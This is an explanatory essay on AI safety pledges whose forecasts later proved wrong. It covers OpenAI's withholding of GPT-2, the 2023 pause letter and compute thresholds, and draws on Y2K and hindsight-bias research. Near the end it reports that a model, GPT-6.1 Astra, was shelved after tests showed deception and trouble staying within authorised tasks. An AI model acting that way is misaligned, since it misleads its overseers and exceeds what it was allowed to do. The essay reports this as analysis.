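# AI safety pledges premised on forecasts that later proved wrong

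## What an AI safety pledge is and how its forecasts can fail

An AI safety pledge is a public commitment by a company, group or government to take or avoid certain actions in order to make artificial intelligence safer. Developers have promised to withhold models from the public and to stop training them under certain conditions. Such promises often depend on predictions. A company may withhold a model because it expects people to misuse it, and a campaign may call for a halt because its members think a dangerous system is near. Critics have since said that events proved several of these predictions wrong. This criticism conflates whether a prediction failed with whether the people who acted on it made a mistake.

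OpenAI made an early pledge of this sort in its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. OpenAI pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

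### The parts of a pledge

It is clear enough what OpenAI promised to do, but harder to say whom it made this promise to. OpenAI declared a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, which cannot enforce a promise. It left the details to "case-by-case agreements" with rivals and set no duration.

A trigger is the observable condition that brings a pledge into force or ends it. In OpenAI's Charter, the typical trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That chance can't be observed directly, so somebody has to estimate it, and OpenAI named nobody to do so. A premise is the factual claim or prediction that justifies a pledge. The Charter's premise is that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time left for safety precautions. Without such a race, a company has little reason to have its staff help a competitor.

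The clause's later history shows that a pledge can fade while its premise holds, so the two need separate treatment. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of what guides the company. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) found no mention in it of stepping aside for anyone, and noted that OpenAI now described itself as "a much larger force in the world" and was competing hard with several rivals. The race OpenAI had feared looks more real than it did in 2018.

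Anthropic (2026) built its safety policy from conditional, or "if-then", commitments, under which stricter safeguards must be in place if a model passes a stated level of capability. A six-month pause, by contrast, starts at once and has a set end date. Some pledges also contain an escape clause, which releases the pledge's maker under stated conditions, such as a competitor pulling ahead.

### Four kinds of premise

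Some pledges depend on a forecast of harm. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) attributed the decision to concerns about malicious uses such as fake news and spam.

Other pledges depend on a forecast of how soon dangerous systems will arrive. For example, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit, explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that it assumed AGI was possible and would arrive "sooner than many expected".

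A rule can also depend on a forecast that a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure, will track danger. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the European Union's AI Act of June 2024 both relied on such a forecast when they set legal thresholds based on amounts of computing.

Finally, some pledges rest on forecasts of what others will do. Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 hoping that competitors and governments would take similar steps. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

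One document can contain more than one kind of forecast. The pause letter was mainly a forecast of pace, but it also relied on a proxy. To identify systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the Future of Life Institute suggested the amount of computation in a training run as "a good proxy".

### Compute, FLOP and frontier models

That computation is called training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, measured in operations per second, would then be the car's speed.

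A figure that recurs in this field is 10^26 FLOP. A chip performing a million billion operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips running nonstop would take about four months. Estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. They leave out trial runs and later tuning. The EU's count also includes later work that improves the model before release.

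Compute became a candidate proxy because a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as its training compute rises. Its capabilities also rise, but less smoothly. The article advises treating a compute threshold (a fixed amount above which a rule applies) as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, not as a full measurement of risk.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, so a model loses that status when better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed. Lawmakers prefer fixed definitions and have sometimes defined the term by a number. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, defined frontier models by a compute threshold.

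### Requests, laws and promises

Two of the four cases are not strictly pledges. The pause letter was a request, and signing it committed no laboratory to anything. Compute thresholds are law, and a developer above the threshold has duties whether or not it agrees to them, although President Trump has revoked the American executive order.

Open letters and laws belong beside voluntary pledges because all three can justify a restraint now by forecasting what will happen. The categories also overlap. The Future of Life Institute hoped its letter would produce "a public commitment to a pause by all labs", which makes the letter a proposed pledge. Anthropic credits voluntary policies, including its own, with helping to inform early AI laws; California, New York and the EU have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The differences matter for blame, because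 a company that drops a promise may let down people who relied on it, whereas a legislature can amend an outdated number.

### Five ways a forecast can disappoint

Calling a forecast "wrong" can mean at least five things, and the scare over the year 2000 (Y2K) includes examples of most of them. Older programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 would look like 1900. Many people expected computers to fail in large numbers at midnight on 31 December 1999, but almost nothing serious happened.

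A forecast can simply be false. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts and industrial equipment, to fail when the year changed to 2000. According to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), tests late in 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001 percent, at least two thousand times lower.

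A forecast can also be right about what will happen but expect it too soon. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year; ten years later he changed the period to two years. The number did keep doubling, but a thousandfold increase that takes ten years at the first rate takes twenty at the second. This kind of error is especially damaging to a pledge with a fixed term, because the pledge can expire before the danger arrives.

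Some forecasts are never tested. During the Y2K rollover, American officials had emergency managers on duty in all fifty states, and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem was confident that this network would have greatly improved the response to a large disaster. No large disaster came, so that claim was never tested. Forecasts stated as odds can be hard to refute even after their date passes. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the psychologist Fischhoff (2003) remarks that nobody can refute a person who puts the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s at 7 percent, or at 98.6 percent, although a person who called it certain was wrong.

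A precaution may prevent the harm its makers predicted. In the official account of Y2K, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the work under United Nations auspices, concluded that repairs had averted a crisis and that the full extent of the threat "will never be known". The economist Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, granted that repairs had prevented some fairly minor problems but judged that most of the worldwide spending, which totaled as much as $500 billion, was wasted. Quiggin's best evidence is that countries and firms that did less suffered no serious failures. Italy started late and worked only on critical systems, while much of Eastern Europe and many small firms in the countries that spent most ignored the problem.

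The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* defends the repairs by pointing out that software patches were shared worldwide, so those who hadn't prepared benefited from the work of those who had. Figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center lend this some support. Repairing a line of mainframe code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but only a few pennies once good automatic tools existed, so latecomers could do the same job cheaply and fast. Quiggin replies that borrowed tools could hardly have protected Italy if the danger lay, as people had warned, in vast numbers of individual devices that each needed checking.

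Both sides can be right, because the Y2K warning combined several forecasts. The forecast about payroll and accounting software on old mainframes was probably sound, and it didn't come true because programmers fixed the code. The forecast about embedded chips was wrong from the start. We can tell the two apart because some places took little precaution. If every country had spent like the United States, a prevented disaster would look the same as an imaginary one.

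The remaining possibility is that the trouble was real and the measure missed it. On the Cooperation Center's official website, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no Y2K incidents, while reliable news services were reporting incidents in those same countries. The incidents were minor, and the senators explained that neither companies nor governments gained anything by reporting a fault they could quietly fix.

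### Failed forecasts and bad decisions

A forecast fails when events contradict it, but whether a decision was bad depends on whether the evidence available at the time justified it, not on what happened next. For example, spending $1 million to guard against a 10 percent chance of losing $50 million is sensible, even though the money will seem wasted nine times out of ten.

The better arguments on both sides of the Y2K dispute respect this distinction. The senators defended the spending by citing testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999, without claiming that later events had confirmed it. Quiggin also argued from evidence available before 2000. Consultants at the Gartner Group had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no failures of critical systems were reported in 1999, he argued, the best estimate for 2000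 was also none. That argument applies to the decision as well as the outcome, but it is stronger against money spent late in 1999 than against money spent in 1998, when nobody had those results.

Makers of AI pledges have sometimes acknowledged in writing that they might be wrong. OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The Future of Life Institute wrote of its assumption about AGI, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

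Readers who know how things turned out tend to forget such doubts or find them disingenuous. Psychologists call this tendency hindsight bias. Once people learn an outcome, they think it was more predictable than it was. In Fischhoff's classic 1975 experiment, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group was told no ending. Each of four other groups was told that a different ending was the true one, so three of the four were misinformed. Students told no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, while those told it had happened gave it 57.2 percent. False endings also raised estimates. The average for a Gurka victory was 21.3 percent among students told no ending and 38.4 percent among those told the Gurkas had won.

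Across four such stories, being told an outcome raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending, and the gap barely shrank, to 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed what people who didn't know the outcome had said, and they overestimated the probability those people had given the reported ending by 8.7 points. Anyone who now judges a decision a company made in 2019 is in a similar position to the students in that third experiment.

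Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two lower-profile failures from 2024 and 2025. So the bias is probably real, but we can't use the 1975 figures to predict how large it will be in a given case.

Hindsight bias leads people to judge failed warnings more harshly, because once nothing has happened, that outcome seems obvious. But people can still have an incentive to warn. Quiggin observed that during Y2K, an official who argued for fixing faults only as they appeared risked being blamed for any disaster, while one who argued for comprehensive repairs risked very little, because if nothing went wrong, the repairs could be credited.

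## A forecast of misuse: OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Given an opening line, it could often continue with a page of coherent prose. Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, remembered searching the output of dialogue systems in late 2016 for a single plausible-sounding sentence, and was "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's news story about English-speaking unicorns.

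### The announcement and the headlines

OpenAI warned that people could use GPT-2 maliciously to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or faked social media posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights (its learned parameters), and published a much smaller version. It did not estimate the probability of any of these uses, and it called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be a mistake.

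OpenAI also acknowledged the model's limits. On familiar topics such as Brexit, GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, so it did not expect to keep the capability to itself. It hoped to limit who would have such a model first and to give the field time to discuss what to do. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

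In MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that if the technology matured, "and I'd give it one or two years", people could use it for disinformation or propaganda. His forecast was more about the text generators of 2020 or 2021 than about GPT-2.

The Independent headlined its story *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), and Wired's headline made nearly the same claim. OpenAI did not say this in its announcement. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's representatives explained that they didn't know GPT-2 to be dangerous but weren't completely sure it was safe. The outlet still partly blamed OpenAI for the coverage, because the organisation had sent selected journalists an embargoed email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing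 AI models in general.

OpenAI said it wasn't sure whether GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, so the uneventful release didn't refute it, as it would have if OpenAI had said the model was too dangerous.

### Why OpenAI held the model back

For *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff about the decision. A senior member, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled that colleagues described the model as "deep fakes for text" during 2018, and that some urged OpenAI not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used the model at an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and was startled by how good the model had become.

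Fear of misuse was one motive for withholding GPT-2, but Cameron and a colleague also described the decision as partly symbolic. They expected much more capable models within a few years and wanted the field to practise holding something back before it had to. Cameron thought that if norms didn't start to change "when it will seem like a big joke", nobody would be ready five years later.

OpenAI also worried that Google would release a similar model first. In January 2019 Google researchers had published a blog post on a related model and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the applications they found exciting. OpenAI's staff assumed that Google would release its work in the usual way, and they wanted to frame the discussion before that happened.

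OpenAI's announcement supports Cameron's account of a symbolic motive. OpenAI wrote there that the field would eventually have to face the question of what to publish, and that it wanted GPT-2 to serve as a case study. Cameron's account is weaker evidence on its own because it dates from 2020, when the row was over and the feared misuse hadn't appeared, which made a symbolic motive convenient to remember.

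### Nine months of staged release

In February OpenAI released a model with 124 million parameters, about a twelfth of the full size, but hadn't yet described a release schedule. In an update in May, it introduced the phrase "staged release", meaning the publication of larger and larger versions with time in between to watch for harm, and released a version with 355 million parameters. It also published a large set of outputs from all four model sizes, so that others could work on detecting them, and began sharing the two largest models privately with partners.

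OpenAI said it released the 355-million-parameter model in May because it considered the model much less risky than the full one, though riskier than the small one, and believed that many groups could already train something similar. It had also considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each model size, how much human help this took, and whether anyone seemed to be misusing the models already released.

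OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, along with a technical report and a template for the legal agreement it had signed with its partners. It planned to release the full model within a few months unless it changed its mind because of a partner's findings or misuse of the August model. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters.

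When OpenAI released the full model in November, it acknowledged that other developers had released larger language models since August. By then the delay did little to protect the public, but OpenAI had kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

### What the Cornell survey measured

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed account of the evidence. OpenAI staff wrote most of the report, with contributions from outside partners. Two of those partners, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch, tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories.

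In the researchers' early work, a person picked out the best samples, as a propagandist might. In one group, 72 percent of readers judged these stories credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. The results showed what the model could do with a human editor but gave little idea of what it would do without one, which is what matters for spam.

In October 2019, Kreps and McCain ran a second survey without the editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all starting from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total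 to run from 1 to 10.

The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 on average, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91, or just under 3 out of 4 on each question. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although 19 readers gave the full model perfect marks and only 14 gave them to the 774-million-parameter model. Some readers noticed nonsense. One complained that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars. Several suspected fake news, but none wrote that they thought the author wasn't human.

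OpenAI cited the small rise in score between the 774-million-parameter model and the full model, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to release the full model. That makes sense if the smaller model is already public, because the extra harm from the next release depends on the difference between them. But the same reasoning could justify releasing almost any model if the steps were small enough. The full model scored 0.84 higher than the 355-million-parameter model, the largest OpenAI had released before August, and that rise is more than four times as large. The survey also covered only one news topic, and its sample was better educated and more Democratic than the country, so it is better evidence of how the models rank than of how many people GPT-2 would fool.

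### Propaganda and detection

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism asked whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their own purposes. They assembled separate collections of white-supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts. The white-supremacist collection consisted of manifestos by mass shooters, and the jihadist one of translated speeches by the leader of Islamic State. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of GPT-2 on each collection. They then prompted each copy with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", used the last sentence of each answer as the next prompt, and joined four answers into one passage. They made about 50 passages with each copy.

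The models quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and when the researchers used a clustering program to sort the passages by topic, the passages separated fairly cleanly by ideology. The method had odd failures. One white-supremacist passage contained several lines of arguments against Christianity, apparently because one of the manifestos sets out such arguments to rebut them. Even so, the study made it hard to argue that GPT-2 was useless to a propagandist. But it couldn't show that any propagandist wanted GPT-2, since only the researchers were known to have built these models.

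OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's text. Humans wrote half the samples and GPT-2 wrote the other half, so guessing would score 50 percent. A simple classifier was 88 percent accurate on the smallest model's output and 74 percent accurate on the full model's. A stronger detector, which OpenAI built by fine-tuning another company's language model, was about 95 percent accurate on the full model's output.

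OpenAI's detector, at 95 percent accuracy, would fail on a real website. Suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector errs 5 percent of the time on both kinds. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be written by humans. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 percent. It published the detector anyway, while admitting that adversaries could use it to practise evasion.

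Fine-tuning made detection harder still. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews but left one of its simpler detectors unchanged, the detector's accuracy dropped to 76 percent. The Middlebury group also saw a steep drop in a small test of a detector from the Allen Institute for AI, which recognised only a small share of the fine-tuned models' passages as machine-written. But that detector almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. The group argued that if it flagged even one or two percent of an account's posts, an analyst would have good reason to suspect the account.

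### What monitoring found

To see how people were using GPT-2, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into people with few skills, people able to build a tool such as a spam bot, and well-funded groups such as those working for states.

Solaiman and colleagues found some discussion of misuse but nobody writing code for it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Most of the people involved didn't understand the technology well enough to do much. The paper attributed the discussion to media attention after the February announcement, which means that OpenAI's warning had, in a small way, drawn the people it was worried about to GPT-2.

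In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is some reason to think that low-skilled attackers were not misusing GPT-2, because they tend to talk in public, but OpenAI conceded that it is almost no reason to think the same of states, which had the most means and motive. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

OpenAI also didn't release the full model until November, so the nine months with little sign of misuse were mainly evidence about the smaller versions. The forecast could have been false, the released models might not have been good enough to be worth misusing, or withholding the best one could have worked. The second explanation seems the most likely. Solaiman and colleagues noted that getting consistently convincing messages out of GPT-2 still took a lot of human supervision, so using it might have saved a spammer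 little work.

### How much time withholding could buy

The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) estimated the cost of copying GPT-2. The model had about ten times the parameters of OpenAI's previous model, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. Renting eighty processors for a month would cost about $50,000, and perhaps twice that with trial and error. Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, concluded that nobody else would have the model for at least a couple of months.

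The first widely known attempt to replicate GPT-2 came from Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, who used free computing from Google and spent about 200 hours and €600–800. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy promised to release the model on 1 July 2019 "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". A long conversation with OpenAI's staff didn't convince Leahy to withhold it, but one with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did. A forum post about the episode, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, quotes the argument that persuaded Leahy, which was that someone will one day build something truly dangerous and safety norms need to exist before then.

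Leahy's copy of GPT-2 turned out to be weaker than even the small model OpenAI had already published, so withholding it protected nobody directly. In *Addendum*, Leahy argued that the copy might still save someone computing time in building a better one.

In August, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of their own version of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that the students had no prior experience in language modelling, that the training would cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard text collections they tried. They reasoned that withholding such a model gave little protection because so many people could build one, and that models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for spotting machine-written text.

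The public got something close to the full GPT-2 six months after the announcement, and OpenAI's own version three months later. Leahy was persuaded to wait, but the length of the delay depends on the group least willing to wait. Suppose six groups can each replicate a model, and each has a 20 percent chance of publishing its version. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent. OpenAI had little way of knowing how close another group was to publishing. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they were mostly unable to find out how far other groups' replications had got.

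A leak can end a staged release even sooner. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its developer first offered it only through a hosted service in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

### The criticisms of 2019

Many researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was a publicity stunt. François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, was among those who called it fear-mongering, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model in advance while no researcher Gardner knew of had. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, jokingly asked whether people should stop having babies, since every new human might spread fake news.

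Lowe, who had interned at OpenAI and knew some of the people involved, granted that OpenAI sought press coverage and stood to gain from it, and that outsiders could not check its motives. But Lowe thought the question OpenAI raised deserved an answer even if the motive was greed. That seems right, because a company can profit from a sound warning, and the replication figures don't depend on OpenAI's motives.

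Other critics thought the model was too ordinary to withhold. In an essay carried by Zeus News, Zachary Lipton called GPT-2 good but unsurprising work, the sort of step that any of dozens of strong laboratories might take within a month or two. Lipton, who had trained a network to fake product reviews in 2015, accepted that machine-written text carried risks but asked what OpenAI achieved by withholding this model. Someone else joked "So it's dangerous now" about the model beating the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points.

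Shevlane treats this as a general difficulty with withholding AI research, because progress comes in small steps spread over many papers and no single model looks dangerous enough to withhold. But small gains on a test can add up to a visible change in what people can do with a model, and Howard reported that every layperson who heard about GPT-2 was stunned. Lipton's timetable was also too short, at least for published models, since the Brown release took six months.

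Anima Anandkumar, a research director at Nvidia, argued that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the least access to computing and did little to stop malicious groups from replicating it. Howard similarly argued that the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government, which could easily spend $100,000, while the people who would have to defend themselves couldn't afford that.

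OpenAI's researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage replied that they weren't confident the model would do more good than harm, and that OpenAI was considering giving vetted researchers access. OpenAI later did so, but only four institutions became partners, after long legal negotiations. According to Shevlane, OpenAI put preventing the model's spread ahead of researchers' access when the two conflicted. This somewhat undercuts OpenAI's case, because if the purpose of the delay was to learn about the risks, it shut out most of the people who could have helped.

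### False or early

The forecast had at least two parts, and they have fared differently. Nobody has produced a serious case of harm that an earlier release of GPT-2 would have caused. A plausible reason, based on the monitoring, is that the model needed too much supervision to save a propagandist much work.

The forecast about later text generators was closer to the truth. Spammers, fraudsters and propagandists now use language models, though far more capable ones than GPT-2. Clark said the technology "could be used" this way in a year or two, a claim so weak that the Middlebury study is nearly enough to confirm it. If the forecast was that automated text would transform disinformation by early 2021, it was wrong about the date and perhaps about the size of the effect.

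There was reason in 2019 to doubt how large the misuse would be. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review that people can easily write fake news without AI. Lowe's answer to that kind of argument was that automation would let a group that couldn't hire thousands of writers run a campaign as if it had. But a campaign also needs accounts, followers and a way past the platforms' defences. Solaiman and colleagues learned from talking to experts that the big platforms relied heavily on signals other than the text, such as shared internet addresses and the timing of posts. They took some reassurance from this, since automating the writing alone wouldn't get an attacker past such checks.

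Clark later concluded that well-informed forecasts of AI risk do come true at some point, but that forecasters are poor at predicting when, at what scale and how severely (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Clark called this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policies.

GPT-2's triviality today is poor evidence about whether the fears of 2019 were correct, though people sometimes use it to settle the matter. According to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026), training the model cost about $43,000 in 2019, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has now trained one of the same class for $72. Karpathy joked that the model once "too dangerous to release" is the new MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which beginners practise. The fall in price is a good measure of how fast the field has moved. But a GPT-2 released today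 would add nothing to what a spammer can already download, even if the original fears had been correct.

### When withholding pays

Whether OpenAI chose well depends on what it could reasonably have believed in February 2019 about four quantities. Let *C* be the loss caused by delay, *H* the size of the feared harm, *a* the share of the harm that delay would avert and *p* the chance that the harm occurs without the delay. Withholding is worthwhile when *p* × *a* × *H* is greater than *C*, so the break-even chance is *C* / (*a* × *H*).

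Suppose delaying release does 1 unit of damage, mostly in lost research and useful products, while the predicted misuse would do 50 units and delay would prevent a fifth of that. Delay then prevents 10 units of damage if the misuse was coming and none if it wasn't, so it is worthwhile when the chance of misuse is above 10 percent.

| Change to the example | Cost of delay | Feared harm | Share averted | Break-even chance |
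|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50 | 1/5 | 10% |
| Delay costs twice as much | 2 | 50 | 1/5 | 20% |
| The harm is ten times larger | 1 | 500 | 1/5 | 1% |
| The harm is a fifth as large | 1 | 10 | 1/5 | 50% |
| Delay averts much less | 1 | 50 | 1/20 | 40% |
| Delay averts almost nothing | 1 | 50 | 1/50 | 100% |

Most of the public argument was about whether GPT-2 was dangerous (*p* and *H*), but the strongest criticisms concerned *a*. Howard and Anandkumar could accept that disinformation was a grave threat and still doubt the decision to withhold the model, because a determined government could copy it anyway. In the last row of the table, withholding isn't worthwhile even when the harm is certain.

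The replications allow a rough guess at *a*. If the misuse would have been spread evenly over five years, and a delay prevents only the misuse that would have occurred during it, a nine-month delay averts 15 percent of the harm and the break-even chance is about 13 percent. If a replication ends the delay after six months, the share falls to 10 percent and the break-even chance rises to 20 percent. For attackers able to train their own copy within two months, the share is about 3 percent, and withholding would be worthwhile only if harm was more likely than not.

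These shares are too low if people use the time to prepare. OpenAI hoped that researchers would build detectors and that the public would grow more sceptical of what it read. Researchers did build some detectors, but 95 percent accuracy wasn't enough to rely on.

The calculation so far leaves out what OpenAI's staff called the symbolic motive. If a trial run teaches lessons worth *L*, the net cost of delay is *C* − *L*. In the first example, lessons worth half a unit would cut the break-even chance from 10 percent to 5, and lessons worth a full unit would make the delay worthwhile even if the feared misuse was impossible. A fire drill is justified in the same way, and it isn't a failed forecast if no fire follows.

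But only lessons that required withholding belong in *L*. Kreps and McCain could have run their survey on a public model, and monitoring for misuse would have worked better if the full model had been released. OpenAI did have to withhold the model to learn how other laboratories would respond, how to share a model privately, and how soon someone would release a comparable one. It learned all three. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington released their own text generator in stages, the start-up Hugging Face held back some of its models, and OpenAI found that every sharing agreement needed its own negotiation. However, a drill that looks like a false alarm may make people somewhat less trusting the next time.

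On these figures, the decision was defensible in February 2019, when nobody knew how quickly others would replicate the model, but harder to defend after the Brown students published in August. Waiting another three months probably did little harm and little good, apart from completing the test case.

### Two decisions of 2026

Commentators brought up GPT-2 again in spring 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos, reportedly because of test results. The comparison is fair insofar as limiting who can use a model protects against misuse by outsiders only until someone else publishes a model that is about as capable. Testing a capability before release gives better grounds for concern than a few striking samples, but a company still can't learn from tests how many people will want to abuse it.

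OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in response to conduct it had already observed, whereas in 2019 it withheld GPT-2 first and gathered most of its evidence afterwards. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, Astra had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that Astra showed more deception and difficulty in staying within authorised tasks.

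Replication matters less in such a case because a rival model with Astra's abilities wouldn't necessarily have its faults. Shelving Astra therefore averts nearly all the harm it would have done. With a cost of 1 and a harm of 50, as in the example above, the break-even chance would be about 2 percent.

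## A forecast of pace: the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 after building it, but the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked laboratories not to build certain models for six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Connor Leahy, who had copied GPT-2 as a student and now ran the AI company Conjecture. Somebody added false names before the institute tightened its checks on signatures. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565.

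### What the signatories asked for

The 2023 letter called for an immediate pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and include every important developer. If the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium.

Companies could keep selling their existing models, and the signatories wanted research to focus on making those models more accurate, easier to interpret and more trustworthy. Meanwhile, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to independent audit. The Future of Life Institute said that any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

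Developers would also help policymakers with measures including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic content from real, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

The institute didn't explain what should happen if the protocols weren't ready after six months. The words "at least" allowed an extension, but nobody had the job of deciding on one.

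### The forecasts behind the request

Most of the signatories' claims were about the present. They wrote that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race", that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", and that nobody was planning for this with enough care. They also quoted a recent OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing, and replied that "that point is now."

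None of these statements includes a date, but a six-month pause makes little sense without some forecasts. The pause would stop nothing unless a laboratory was going to train a model beyond GPT-4 in those months. The signatories also had to assume that six months was long enough to produce useful protocols, and that laboratories or governments might agree to the request.

An early version of the letter made a specific claim about timing. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained in April 2023 that it described GPT-5 as already in training. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said. The Decoder (2023) pointed out that this denial conflicted with an analysis the bank Morgan Stanley published in February. Altman had a motive to play the matter down, but GPT-5's eventual release date makes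 his denial easy to believe. The institute removed the claim, and the final text doesn't mention GPT-5.

### When models beyond GPT-4 arrived

The first model clearly beyond GPT-4 in training compute, the institute's suggested proxy, was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced on 6 December 2023, eight and a half months after the letter. The dataset *Compute-intensive models* lists GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Gemini 1.0 Ultra at about 5 × 10^25, or 2.4 times as much. Google hasn't published the figure, and some outside estimates are as high as 10^26.

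A training run of that size takes roughly four months, and Google needed time to test Gemini Ultra afterwards. So Google probably did much of the training between March and September 2023, when the pause would have been in force. At least one laboratory was about to do the kind of training the signatories wanted to stop. But the result gave little cause for alarm, since most users found Gemini Ultra about as good as GPT-4.

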